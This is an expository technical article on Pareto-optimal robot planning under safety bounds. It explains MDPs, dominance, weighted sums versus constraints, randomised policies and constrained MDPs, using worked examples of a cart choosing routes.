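# Pareto-optimality guarantees for robot planning under a safety bound

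## What a planner computes and what a proof about it says

A robot planner is a program that works out what a robot should do in each situation it may meet. A robot usually has several goals at once. A cart that carries parts around a workshop, for example, should arrive quickly, use little battery power and hit nobody, but the quickest plan often isn't the safest or the most energy-efficient. Researchers therefore often settle for a Pareto-optimal plan rather than one that is best on every goal. A plan is Pareto optimal when no other plan does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one.

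Designers of robots that move among people can add a safety bound, a limit on risk or loss that a plan must meet to be considered. Some planners come with a mathematical proof that the plans they return meet the bound and are Pareto-optimal among all plans that meet it. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) gives such a proof for robots that should behave as the people around them expect. How much protection such a proof offers depends on exactly what it proves, which takes some definitions to explain.

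### A cart at a door

Most of these proofs are about Markov decision processes, or MDPs. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

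Suppose the cart has to reach a workbench on the far side of a door that sticks. There are three states: at the door, halfway round a detour, and at the bench. At the door, the cart can push or take the detour. A push gets it to the bench with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it at the door. The detour always works but takes two steps. The only reward is 10 for reaching the bench, which ends the run. Let γ be 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth.

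A policy is a rule that fixes what the cart does in each state, such as "always push". The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards: 10 if the first push works, 9 if it takes two pushes, 8.1 if it takes three. The value of a policy in a state is its expected return from there, the average over all the ways the run might go. Going round has a value of 9 at the door, because the reward always comes one step late. Pushing needs a small equation, since a failed push puts the cart back where it began, one step later:

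V = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V

This gives V = 8 / 0.82, or about 9.76, so pushing is the better policy. The equation is a case of the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow it. Most standard planning algorithms for MDPs solve this equation.

Listing every policy and comparing them would work here, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. With twenty states and four actions in each, there are 4^20 policies that fix one action per state, which is more than a trillion. Roijers and colleagues restate an old theorem that in an MDP with one reward, some policy that fixes one action per state is at least as good as every other policy, from every starting state. The cart could also toss a coin at the door, or push twice and then go round, but neither can beat the best fixed policy. So "optimal" has a clear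 meaning, and a planner can search for the one best value in each state instead of comparing every policy.

### Three routes, none of them best

In a multi-objective MDP, each step yields one reward per objective, so a policy's value is a list of numbers. Two such lists may have no natural order, so it may no longer be clear which policy is better.

Suppose the same cart can take any of three routes to another building, and the designer scores each route by its duration and its probability of collision.

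| Route | Minutes | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 10% |
| Middle | 8 | 4% |
| Slow | 10 | 0% |

Lower values are better in both columns. *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP*, the guide to a software package for such problems, explains that reversing the sign fits values like these into a framework that maximises. Four minutes then become a reward of −4.

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The fast route is four minutes shorter than the middle one, but its collision probability is six percentage points higher. The middle route is two minutes shorter than the slow one, and its collision probability is four points higher. In every pair the quicker route is also the riskier, so none of the three dominates another. The middle route would dominate a fourth route that took nine minutes with a 5% chance of collision,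 and the planner could discard that route without knowing how the user weighs time against safety. Dominance is attractive because, as Roijers and colleagues point out, it assumes almost nothing about the user's preferences, only that more of one objective is better when the others stay the same.

A policy is Pareto-optimal in a class of policies if no policy in the class dominates it. The Pareto set contains all such policies, and the Pareto front contains their scores, here the three pairs in the table. Roijers and colleagues apply the word "front" to the policies themselves, whereas *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) reserves it for the scores. The second usage is clearer because two policies can behave differently and score the same. *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision* (Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas, 2020)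 shows that the number of solutions is exponential or infinite in the great majority of interesting cases, so many planners return an approximation or a single member of the set.

All three routes in the table are Pareto-optimal among the three, including the fast one, on which the cart hits something in one run out of ten. The fast route would still be Pareto-optimal if that figure were 90%, because a policy that dominated it would have to be at least as fast, and no other route is. A policy that beats all others on one measure is Pareto-optimal however badly it does on the rest. Pareto optimality rules out giving something up for no gain, but it doesn't limit how much risk a policy takes.

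Without a safety bound, the Pareto set can include a fast but reckless route. A sensible person choosing from the whole set would reject it. But Hanni and colleagues, for example, offer a quicker version of their method that returns only one member of the set, and that member could be the reckless route.

### Pricing the risk or bounding it

One way to keep the cart off the fast route is to penalise collisions and combine everything into one number. Some researchers think this is always possible. Roijers and colleagues quote Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. They reply, mostly on practical grounds, that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives, and that a committee may not agree on any weights.

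Weighted sums raise a further difficulty when one of the objectives is safety, as the three routes show. If each percentage point of collision probability counts as half a minute, the fast route totals 4 + 5 = 9 minutes and the other two total 10 each, so the planner picks the fast route. If each point counts as 0.7 minutes, the totals become 11, 10.8 and 10, so the planner picks the slow route. A modest change in a weight that nobody can measure has moved the collision probability from 10% to zero. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that a method that treats safety as one more objective does not guarantee it, because the outcome depends on the weights. The Boston University thesis *PO-RRT* (2026), on path planning for robots, objects to weighted sums on similar grounds.

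A safety bound excludes any route that is too risky, however much time it saves. If the designer requires a collision probability of at most 5%, the fast route is excluded. Roijers and colleagues describe constraints this way, ranking any policy that breaks one below every policy that meets them all, whatever their other scores. The middle and slow routes remain, and neither dominates the other, so both are Pareto-optimal within the bound. With a limit of 3%, only the slow route remains, and with a limit of 10%, all three do. The mathematics works equally well for each of these limits, so all of the protection against collisions comes from the limit the designer chooses and none from the Pareto part of the guarantee.

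In Li and colleagues' formal definition of the combined property, a policy is Pareto-optimal within the bound if it meets the bound and is not dominated by any other policy that does. Applying the bound before checking for dominance can give a different result from checking for dominance first. The order doesn't matter in the table, because the designer limits collision probability, which is also one of the measures compared. Any route that dominates a permitted route must be at least as safe, so the bound permits it too.

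But suppose the designer limits collisions to 5% and compares the routes only on minutes and battery use. The fast route uses 2% of the battery, the middle route 4% and the slow route 3%, so the fast route, which is also the quickest, dominates both of the others. A planner that first found the Pareto set and then removed the unsafe routes would have none left. A planner that applies the bound first keeps the middle and slow routes, since the middle route is quicker and the slow route uses less battery. Li and colleagues warn that a policy can be Pareto-optimal among the safe ones even though an unsafe policy dominates it. The everyday summary "no other plan does better" is then false as it stands, because a better plan exists but exceeds the collision limit.

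In this literature, a policy is "safe" if it meets the stated bound in the stated model. Meeting the bound may or may not be closely related to whether anyone gets hurt.

The two parts of such a guarantee, Pareto optimality and the safety bound, have separate histories. White (1982), in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes*, studied MDPs with several rewards and their "efficient", or Pareto-optimal, policies. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a unified treatment of minimising one cost while keeping others below fixed limits. Hanni and colleagues, at Arizona State University, combined a bound with a Pareto set for robots that work near people, and *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (2025) continues that work. Skysong Innovations mentions the proofs in *Safe Explicable Robot Planning* (2024), a notice offering the university's method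 for licensing, shortly before listing autonomous driving and medical robotics as possible uses.

### If the premises hold

A proof of this kind shows that the planner's output has the stated property if the model, the objectives and the class of policies are as assumed. It gives no evidence that those assumptions hold.

The planner for the cart at the door chose to push because its model put the chance of success at 0.8. If the hinge has rusted and the true chance is 0.4, pushing is worth 4 / 0.46, or about 8.70, while the detour is worth 9. The planner still returns "push", and the proof that pushing is optimal in its model is still valid, but the cart does worse than it would have done on the detour. Safety bounds can fail this way too. If people use the middle route more than the designer assumed and the true collision probability there is 6%, a cart that takes it breaks the 5% limit,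 even though its certificate is still valid for the model.

Occasionally a proof depends on a premise that nobody had stated. In 1982 White extended the Bellman equations from single rewards to lists of rewards. Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, constructed a case that satisfies White's assumptions but in which the extended equations fail. Mifrani also showed that the equations hold if the class of policies includes certain ones that depend on more than the present state, if the transitions involve no chance, or if the process lasts at most three time steps. So whether the equations hold can depend on which policies are being compared.

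For planners that combine a Pareto set with a safety bound, most of the weight rests on six premises:

- The class of policies. Hanni and colleagues compare only policies that fix one action per state. Li and colleagues admit policies that draw actions by chance, and their proof that the method can reach every point on the front depends on this.
- The kind of bound. A limit on expected total cost over a whole run is a different requirement from a limit at each step, and a designer who asks for one may not get the other.
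- The objective, and whether the reward measures what people care about. Hanni and colleagues place their bound on the robot's return, on the assumption that unsafe behaviour earns a low one.
- The human's model. A planner that aims to match people's expectations needs a description of what they expect, and Hanni and colleagues assume that the planner has it.
- Discrete states that the robot observes exactly. *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP* states this assumption openly. A real cart moves through continuous space, and its camera can miss a person in a doorway.
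- The transition probabilities. Hanni and colleagues take the robot's model as the truth. Li and colleagues let the robot learn the probabilities as it goes, but to keep every trial within the limits their main algorithms must start from a policy that is already known to be safe, with some margin to spare.

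## Pareto-optimal compared with which policies, and on which measures

The cart with three routes to another building could go fast (4 minutes, 10% chance of collision), middle (8 minutes, 4%) or slow (10 minutes, 0%), and none of the three dominated another. If the cart instead chooses at random before it sets off, taking the fast route with probability 0.4 and the slow one with probability 0.6, its expected time is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.6 minutes and its collision probability is 0.4 × 10% = 4%. This policy is faster on average than the middle route and no riskier, so it dominates the middle route. The middle route is therefore Pareto-optimal among the three fixed routes, but not when the cart may also choose between them at random.

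Any lottery that picks the fast route with a probability between one third and 40% dominates the middle route.

Enlarging the class of policies can only make Pareto optimality harder to achieve, so "Pareto-optimal among all policies" is a stronger claim than "Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies". Hanni and colleagues compare only deterministic policies, which fix a single action per state, so their proof does not rule out a randomized policy that dominates the robot's policy.

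Whether the larger class is the right one also depends on the measures. The lottery's expected time is 7.6 minutes, but each run takes either 4 or 10, and two runs in five use a route with a one-in-ten chance of hitting something. If the parts have to arrive within nine minutes, the middle route always delivers them on time, while the lottery is late on three runs out of five. If a designer scores routes by the chance of arriving on time instead of by expected minutes, the middle route dominates the lottery. It also dominates the fast route, since both are always on time.

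### How much a policy may randomise and remember

Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives*, worked out how large a class of policies is worth considering when every measure is an expected discounted sum of rewards. Their example has a single choice between two states. One state gives a reward of 1 per step on the first objective forever, and the other does the same on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, a deterministic policy scores (9, 0) or (0, 9). Choosing by a fair coin flip scores (4.5, 4.5), which no deterministic policy can reach, even one that uses the full history. Allowing randomisation in this example keeps both deterministic policies in the Pareto set and adds infinitely many others, one for each bias of the coin.

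Memory, by contrast, does not expand the set of values that policies can achieve. For any policy and starting state, Chatterjee and colleagues construct a policy that depends only on the current state, may randomise, and has the same value on every objective. The construction uses the discounted frequency of each action in each state, which is the expected number of times the robot takes that action there, with later occasions counting for less. A policy's value on any objective is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so two policies with the same frequencies have the same values.

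For example, the cart at the sticking door could follow the policy "push twice, then go round". It always makes the first push and makes the second only if the first fails, so the discounted frequency of pushing is 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18. It starts the detour only after two failures, so the discounted frequency of going round is 0.2² × 0.9² = 0.0324. A cart with no memory can match both frequencies by pushing with probability 1.18 / (1.18 + 0.0324), about 97.3%, whenever it is at the door, and otherwise going round. Both policies have a value of about 9.73, and they would also tie on wear to the hinge if the designer counted it.

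The result holds for discounted sums. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, instead score policies by the probability that a whole run has certain properties, and under this measure a policy may need both randomisation and memory. For example, suppose a cart must visit a storeroom before it goes to the workbench, and both rooms are off the same hall. Where the cart should go from the hall depends on whether it has already been to the storeroom. The designer can add that fact to the state, but this makes the model larger.

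### Weighted sums and the route they miss

A planner can find a Pareto-optimal policy without comparing policies in pairs. It multiplies each objective by a positive weight, adds the results, and solves the ordinary planning problem with that sum as the single reward. If another policy dominated the one the planner found, it would score at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Since every weight is positive, its weighted sum would then be higher, which is impossible because the planner's policy already has the highest sum.

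An MDP with one reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude from this that some deterministic policy is undominated even by policies that use randomisation and memory. A designer who wants to avoid randomised policies can therefore have the strong form of the guarantee, though not for every trade-off.

The middle route shows what goes missing. If each percentage point of collision probability counts as *w* minutes, the totals are:

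fast: 4 + 10*w*; middle: 8 + 4*w*; slow: 10

The middle route beats the fast one only if *w* is above 4/6, or about 0.67, and beats the slow one only if *w* is below 0.5. No number is both, so no weight selects the middle route. At *w* = 0.6, for example, the fast and slow routes both total 10 and the middle one totals 10.4.

A weighted sum can't select the middle route because a lottery between the fast and slow routes dominates it. At any positive weights, the lottery has a lower total than the middle route. The lottery's total is the average of its two routes' totals, so at least one of those routes must also have a lower total than the middle route. For a finite set of routes the converse also holds, so weighted sums miss exactly those undominated routes that some lottery would dominate. A robot that may choose its route by lottery loses nothing by this. But a designer who won't let a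 lottery send a cart down a route with a 10% collision risk has good reason to want the middle route, and can't get it from a weighted sum.

The proof also requires every weight to be strictly positive. If collisions have zero weight, the planner scores the fast route no better than another four-minute route on which the cart hits something nine times out of ten. That other route is weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no route is strictly better on every measure. It isn't fully Pareto-optimal, because the fast route takes the same time and is safer. A proof of weak optimality therefore doesn't rule out a robot taking a large risk for no benefit.

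Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2024), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems Using Weighted Maximization*, propose a cost that reaches the missing routes. They judge a plan by its largest weighted score instead of the sum:

cost = max(*w*₁*f*₁, …, *w*ₙ*f*ₙ) + ρ(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₙ)

The *f*s are the plan's scores, where lower is better, and ρ is a very small positive number that breaks ties to exclude plans that are only weakly Pareto-optimal. With a weight of 1 on minutes and 2 on percentage points, and ignoring the tie-break, the largest weighted score is 20 for the fast route, 10 for the slow one and 8 for the middle one. These weights follow a general rule for selecting a particular Pareto-optimal plan, which is to set each weight to one divided by that plan's own score (if none of its scores is zero). The plan's largest weighted score is then 1, and any plan that did as well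 would have to match or beat it on every measure. Wilde and colleagues also restate the older result that weighted sums give only Pareto-optimal plans, but they allow weights of zero, for which the result can fail in the way just described.

Dents in the front are common in robotics, and weighted sums find no plans there. For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not through the middle, and the plans on each side can leave a dent. In simulation, Wilde and colleagues drew 200 sets of weights for each of several problems, including a path round two obstacles, a car sharing a three-lane road with a human driver, and a roadmap of 1,000 points. The weighted maximum gave more distinct plans and smaller gaps than the weighted sum in every case. The margin was wide for the two obstacles and narrower for the car.

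A weighted maximum takes more computing time than a weighted sum. With a weighted sum, each stretch of corridor has a single score, and the planner can discard all but the lowest-scoring way to reach each junction. With a weighted maximum, a quick and risky start may turn out better or worse than a slow and safe one depending on the rest of the route, so the planner has to keep every undominated way to reach each junction. Wilde and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. For planners that work in continuous space, the change adds little difficulty. Over 1,000 trials on a roadmap of 2,000 points, a version that kept at most 50 partial paths per point came within 0.1% of the lowest possible score. It took about 250 times as long as Dijkstra's standard shortest-path algorithm but finished in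 under three seconds, and adding an estimate of the score for the rest of the route cut that to less than half a second. That is fast enough for a cart that plans before it leaves, but probably too slow for one that must replan when somebody steps out of a doorway.

### Computing the whole front

Someone choosing between trade-offs needs to see most or all of the Pareto front. Randomised policies give the front a convenient shape. Choosing at random between two policies can produce any score on the straight line between theirs, so the achievable scores form a convex set. Chatterjee and colleagues state this for the Pareto-optimal points, but in general it is true only of the full set of achievable scores, because a third policy may dominate a random choice between two Pareto-optimal ones.

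In *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000) define an ε-approximate Pareto curve for fronts too large to list. It is a set of solutions such that, for every other solution, some member of the set is within a factor of 1 + ε of it on all objectives. To prove that a small set always exists, they divide the space of scores into boxes whose upper edge in each direction is 1 + ε times the lower edge, and keep one Pareto-optimal solution from each box that contains any. If scores run from 1 to 1,000 and ε is 0.1, each objective needs 73 intervals. Two objectives make 5,329 boxes, most of them empty, and three make 389,017. The number of boxes grows polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/ε, but exponentially with the number of objectives.

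Knowing that a small set exists doesn't yet provide a way to compute it. Chatterjee and colleagues supply one for MDPs by making the discounted frequencies the unknowns of a linear program, an optimisation problem in which everything is a weighted sum. Write *x*(*s*, *a*) for the frequency of action *a* in state *s*. The only constraints are that no frequency is negative and that every state balances:

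Σₐ *x*(*s*, *a*) = start(*s*) + γ Σᵤ Σ_b P(*s* | *u*, *b*) *x*(*u*, *b*)

The left side is how often the robot is in *s*. On the right, start(*s*) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others, and the double sum counts arrivals from every state *u* by every action *b*. Each objective is a weighted sum of the *x*s. The solution also gives the policy, in which the robot takes action *a* in *s* with probability *x*(*s*, *a*) divided by the sum of the *x*s for *s*. The method of Papadimitriou and Yannakakis then gives an approximate front in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε, but again exponential in the number of objectives.

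Similar results hold for other measures. Etessami and colleagues approximate the Pareto front for probabilities of several properties in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) contains a theorem of the same form for long-run average rewards. It also covers trade-offs between expected averages and the probability that the averages reach given levels. Mapping all of these trade-offs triples the number of objectives, and the running time grows exponentially with that number.

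If policies may randomise, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some policy achieves a given list of target scores. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the same question about deterministic policies is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Finding one deterministic Pareto-optimal policy is still easy, because optimising a weighted sum of the scores produces one for any positive weights, but finding one with a particular balance between the scores is hard. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis report a milder version of this problem for routes on a map. Deciding whether a given pair of costs lies exactly on the front is NP-hard, but an algorithm can compute an approximate front for shortest paths in polynomial time.

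Accuracy within a factor of 1 + ε can still allow a large difference in collision rates. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis state their general theory for scores to be maximised, so a designer would naturally measure safety as the probability of a run without a collision. With ε = 0.05, a policy that avoids collisions in 95% of runs then counts as close to one that avoids them in 99.75%, because 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, even though it collides in twenty times as many runs.

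### Covering a front with few plans

Each point on the front may require a full run of a slow planner. Most robotics software also uses weighted sums, and evenly spaced weights waste runs because many of them return nearly the same plan. In *Regret-Based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multiobjective Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Wilde and colleagues (2024) choose the weights by regret. The regret of reusing a plan is how much its weighted sum, under the weights the user actually wants, exceeds that of the best plan for those weights. If the user counts a percentage point as 0.7 minutes and the cart reuses the plan computed for 0.5, it takes the fast route, whose weighted sum is 11, when the slow route's is 10, so the regret is 1.

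The cost of a fixed plan is linear in the weights, so the best achievable cost is the lower edge of a set of straight lines. Between two weights the planner has already solved, the best cost is at most that of either solved plan and at least the value on the straight line joining the two solved costs. The gap between these limits bounds the regret. The algorithm repeatedly solves the case where this bound is largest, and when it stops, it reports the largest regret that can remain.

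In simulations of a car-like vehicle trading path length against jerky motion, three weights chosen this way did about as well as ten evenly spaced ones. In an example with seven weights, the worst regret was about a tenth of the worst regret from even spacing. The method depends on a solver that finds true optima. Botros and colleagues used it with only an approximate solver to send 20 robots round 20 sites with deadlines. The basic version stopped improving after three iterations and evenly spaced weights eventually overtook it, but an adapted version fixed this.

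A set of plans can have low regret without covering the Pareto front. In the three-route example, the fast and slow plans together give zero regret for every possible weight, even though they leave out the middle route. Because regret is itself a weighted sum, it also fails to detect a missing Pareto-optimal plan that isn't best under any weight.

*ROBBO* (Boffadossi, Leonesio and Fagiano, 2026) avoids the blind spot for problems with two objectives, provided the front is a continuous curve. The user sets a tolerance for each objective in its own units. No point on the front can dominate another, so the curve between two neighbouring known points must lie in the box between them. The algorithm keeps sampling where the uncertainty is greatest until the uncertainty is within the tolerances everywhere. Once the two ends of the front are known, the maximum number of samples it can need is also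 known. In a simulated two-axis positioning system that traded tracking error against completion time, the maximum was 20 and the algorithm used 7. Two established methods, also given 7 samples, missed the tolerances. The cart's front is made of three separate routes, so it isn't continuous and the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

### Rewards that are never dominated

Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, start from a notion of better behaviour and ask which single rewards respect it, rather than starting from objectives and asking how to combine them, as designers usually do. Each state is a goal, an obstacle or background, and a run ends when it reaches a goal or an obstacle. One policy dominates another if, by every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at least one of these probabilities differs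 at some step. A dominant policy must therefore do at least as well on two measures at every time step, so many pairs of policies are incomparable.

The return from wandering among background states forever is *c*, the background reward divided by 1 − γ. The theorem is that if the obstacle reward is below *c* and the goal reward is above it, the optimal policy is Pareto-optimal whatever the transition probabilities. Relative to *c*, reaching a goal at step *t* adds a gain of γᵗ(goal reward − *c*), and hitting an obstacle adds a loss of γᵗ(obstacle reward − *c*). Both shrink with delay. A policy that dominated the optimal one would reach goals sooner or more often and hit obstacles later or less often, so it would have a higher value, which is impossible. The printed proof leaves out runs that never end, but the theorem still holds because those runs add nothing relative to *c*.

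The condition is easy to miss. In a small grid world with a patch of lava and a discount factor of 0.9, a designer might set the reward for lava at −1, background at −0.9 and the goal at 0. These rewards rank the three in the right order, but wandering forever is worth −9, so ending the run in the lava scores better. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 reward functions at random with lava lowest and the goal highest, and 90.5% of them led to dominated policies.

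Rewards that meet the condition can still lead to very different behaviour. Let the background reward be −0.1, so that *c* is −1. A goal worth 1,000 with lava at −1.1 meets the condition, and at equal delay the robot would accept about ten thousand falls into the lava for one arrival at the goal. A goal worth −0.9 with lava at −1,000 also meets it, but the robot would then give up nearly ten thousand arrivals to avoid one fall. Zhou and colleagues ask whether a 5% better chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8% higher chance of hitting an obstacle, but they choose to be indifferent and "simply deem" every Pareto-optimal policy desirable. This does no harm in their experiments, which mostly measure how fast simulated agents learn. For a cart moving among people, however, users would mainly want to know how many collisions the robot would accept for each extra arrival.

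### Who picks from the set

The usual reply is that the user should pick the policy and the planner should only lay out the options. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis describe the approximate curve as something to show a customer. Boffadossi and colleagues leave the final choice to a "decision maker". In the positioning example they made this choice themselves, picking a point near the bend of the curve, where accepting a little tracking error greatly reduces the time. The reply has some merit, because a well-covered front spares people the hypothetical weighing that Roijers and colleagues warned about.

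A person can choose among the Pareto-optimal policies only if they see the set. When a planner returns a single policy, somebody's weights or the algorithm's search order has already determined the choice.

Botros and colleagues test how well a learner can infer a user's preferences from a few comparisons, using simulated users who choose between two trajectories at a time. The learner made smaller errors when it started from plans chosen by regret than when it started from plans for uniformly sampled weights. But these simulated users decide by a weighted sum, and real users may not. A real user might reasonably prefer the middle route to both the fast one and the slow one. No weights can reproduce both choices, so a learner that assumes a weighted sum would have to treat one of them as a mistake.

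The user may also not be the person at risk. A warehouse manager who picks the fast route saves six minutes compared with the slow one, while whoever is walking down the corridor faces a 10% chance of a collision. Asking the manager more carefully wouldn't help that person, but a safety bound might. A 5% limit would rule out the fast route. The 40/60 lottery sends the cart down the fast route on two runs out of five, for an overall collision probability of 4%. The manager could still pick it if the limit applies to the average over all runs, but not if it applies to each route the cart takes.

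## Kinds of safety bound and the theorems for each

A designer can limit collisions in at least four ways. The first is to cap the expected number of collisions per run, for example at 0.05. The second is to cap the probability that a run includes a collision, for example at one in twenty. The third, which is stricter, is to set a limit that every run must meet, such as no collisions whatever the people nearby do. The fourth is to rank safety above speed but let the cart give up a little safety (the slack) to save time. Different theorems cover each kind of bound, and the cart can take a different route under each.

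### Limits on expected cost

A constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP with one or more added costs, such as collisions, and a limit on the expected total of each. The aim is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve within the limits. The linear program of Chatterjee and colleagues, whose unknowns *x*(*s*, *a*) are the discounted frequencies of each action in each state, needs only one more constraint to solve this problem. Researchers call the full list of a policy's frequencies its occupancy measure. If *r* is the reward, *c* the cost and *d* the limit, the program is:

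maximise Σₛ Σₐ *r*(*s*, *a*) *x*(*s*, *a*)

subject to

Σₐ *x*(*s*, *a*) = start(*s*) + γ Σᵤ Σ_b P(*s* | *u*, *b*) *x*(*u*, *b*) for every state *s*

Σₛ Σₐ *c*(*s*, *a*) *x*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *d*

*x*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0 for every *s* and *a*

The first set of constraints, the flow equations, is the same as before. A second cost would add another line like the one for *c*.

If any policy meets the limit, an optimal one exists. Each policy's frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the permitted frequencies form a closed and bounded set. A linear objective reaches a maximum on such a set. As before, the solution converts into a policy that may randomise but needs no memory.

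An optimal policy also needs very little randomisation. This linear program has an optimum at a corner of the permitted region, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of constraints, which is *n* + 1 for *n* states and one limit. Each state the robot visits needs at least one positive unknown, for the action it takes there, so at most one is left over. States it never visits don't add to the surplus, because their equations contain only zeros. Some optimal policy therefore fixes one action in every state except at most one, where it chooses randomly between two. With three limits, there are at most three extra actions. Altman's 1999 book covers these results in detail.

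For the three routes there is only one decision, so the program is tiny. If *f*, *m* and *s* are the probabilities of taking the fast, middle and slow routes, a 5% limit gives:

minimise 4*f* + 8*m* + 10*s*, subject to *f* + *m* + *s* = 1 and 10*f* + 4*m* ≤ 5

The best single route within the limit is the middle one, which takes 8 minutes. The program does better with *f* = *s* = 0.5, a lottery that takes 7 minutes on average and has a collision probability of exactly 5%. But half of its runs take the fast route, where the collision probability is 10%, twice the limit.

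Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 5% is for. The theorem guarantees the average over all runs, so an insurer covering a thousand runs would expect 50 collisions, as the designer agreed. But somebody who meets the cart on a fast run faces a 10% risk, and by then the cart's controller already has the result of the coin toss.

The program also gives the time saved by loosening the limit. Each extra percentage point lets the cart switch a tenth of its runs from the slow route to the fast one, which saves 0.6 minutes. In a weighted sum that uses 0.6 minutes per percentage point as its weight, the two routes and every lottery between them tie. A penalty can therefore identify the two routes, but the limit is needed to determine how often the cart uses each.

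*Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a robot that must cover five units of distance. A fast move covers two units with a 30% chance of failure, and a slow move covers one unit with a 5% chance. The robot's cautious plan saves its only fast move for the end and reaches the goal about 86% of the time. A second plan adds a fast move at the start and succeeds about 67% of the time. To reach the goal on 74% of runs, the paper's method chooses between the plans at random at the start of each run, picking the cautious plan with probability 0.4 and the second plan, which fails about a third of the time, with probability 0.6.

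The other measure is the time left from a budget of five steps. A successful run of three fast moves leaves two steps, but always moving fast leaves 2.81 steps on average, because a robot that fails early has more of its budget left. This flaw would matter outside an illustration.

The optimum of a constrained MDP is guaranteed to be only weakly Pareto-optimal on return and cost. Any policy that dominated it would have no higher cost, so it would also meet the limit. That policy couldn't have a higher return, because the optimum already has the highest return within the limit, but it could have the same return and a lower cost. A planner can rule this out, and so guarantee full Pareto optimality, by solving a second program that minimises the cost while holding the return at its best value.

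### Why the starting point matters

In an ordinary MDP, one policy is optimal from every starting state, because the best action depends only on what lies ahead. This no longer holds when a limit applies to the whole run. Suppose carts start from depot A, next to the junction where the three routes begin, or from depot B, on the far side of a loading bay. Carts continue after a collision. Crossing the bay causes 0.03 collisions on average, and the limit is 0.05 per run.

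A cart from A can take the fast route half the time. A cart from B has only 0.02 left at the junction, so it can take the fast route on just one run in five. The best policy at the junction differs for the two carts, even though the routes ahead are the same. The cart from B has to take the fast route less often because of the bay it has already crossed, even if it touched no one there.

If half the carts start at each depot and the designer applies the limit to the average over both, an optimal policy takes the fast route from the junction 35% of the time. Runs from A then average 0.035 collisions and runs from B average 0.065, so the overall average meets the limit while the average from B exceeds it. A designer can prevent this by applying the limit separately to runs from each state, as Hanni and colleagues do with their bound on return.

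### Limits on the probability of a bad event

The expected number of collisions and the probability of a collision can differ widely. A cart with a 1% chance of hitting twenty people in a queue causes 0.2 collisions per run on average, but 99% of its runs have no collisions. The expected number is always at least as high as the probability, so capping the expected number at 0.05 also caps the probability at 5%. But a cap on the probability doesn't limit how many people the cart hits in a run that has a collision.

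Discounting weakens the expected-cost limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, a collision at step 20 counts as only about 0.12 of a collision, so a policy could meet a discounted limit of 0.05 with a 41% chance of hitting somebody at that step. Discounting makes sense for rewards that are worth less when they come late, but a late collision does as much harm as an early one.

To bound the collision probability itself, a planner can count 1 for the first collision and 0 for later ones, without discounting. The expected total for a run is then the probability of a collision, and linear programming applies again, provided that the model's state records whether a collision has happened.

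Designers often care about more complicated events, such as going to the workbench before the storeroom, which can be described in linear temporal logic. In *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) build formulas in this logic by joining statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the cart is in the storeroom", with "and", "not", "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The rule against going to the workbench before the storeroom becomes "not at the workbench until in the storeroom".

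A planner can't check such a formula from the robot's present state alone, so it first translates the formula into an automaton. This is a state machine that reads what is true at each step and stores only the history needed to check the formula. For the storeroom rule, three states are enough: the cart hasn't visited the storeroom yet, it has visited, or it has broken the rule. The planner then forms the product of the MDP and the automaton, in which each state pairs a state of the robot with a state of the automaton. In the product, being in the hall before visiting the storeroom is a different state from being in the hall afterwards.

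Some formulas concern runs that never end, such as "always return to the charger eventually". Fu and Topcu's automaton accepts a run if it visits certain states only finitely often and at least one of certain others infinitely often. The planner looks for groups of product states in which the robot can stay forever while satisfying this condition. From inside such a group, the robot can satisfy the formula with probability 1. Maximizing the probability of satisfying the formula therefore means maximizing the probability of reaching one of these groups, which is an ordinary planning problem. This is difficult for long formulas because the automaton can be enormous.

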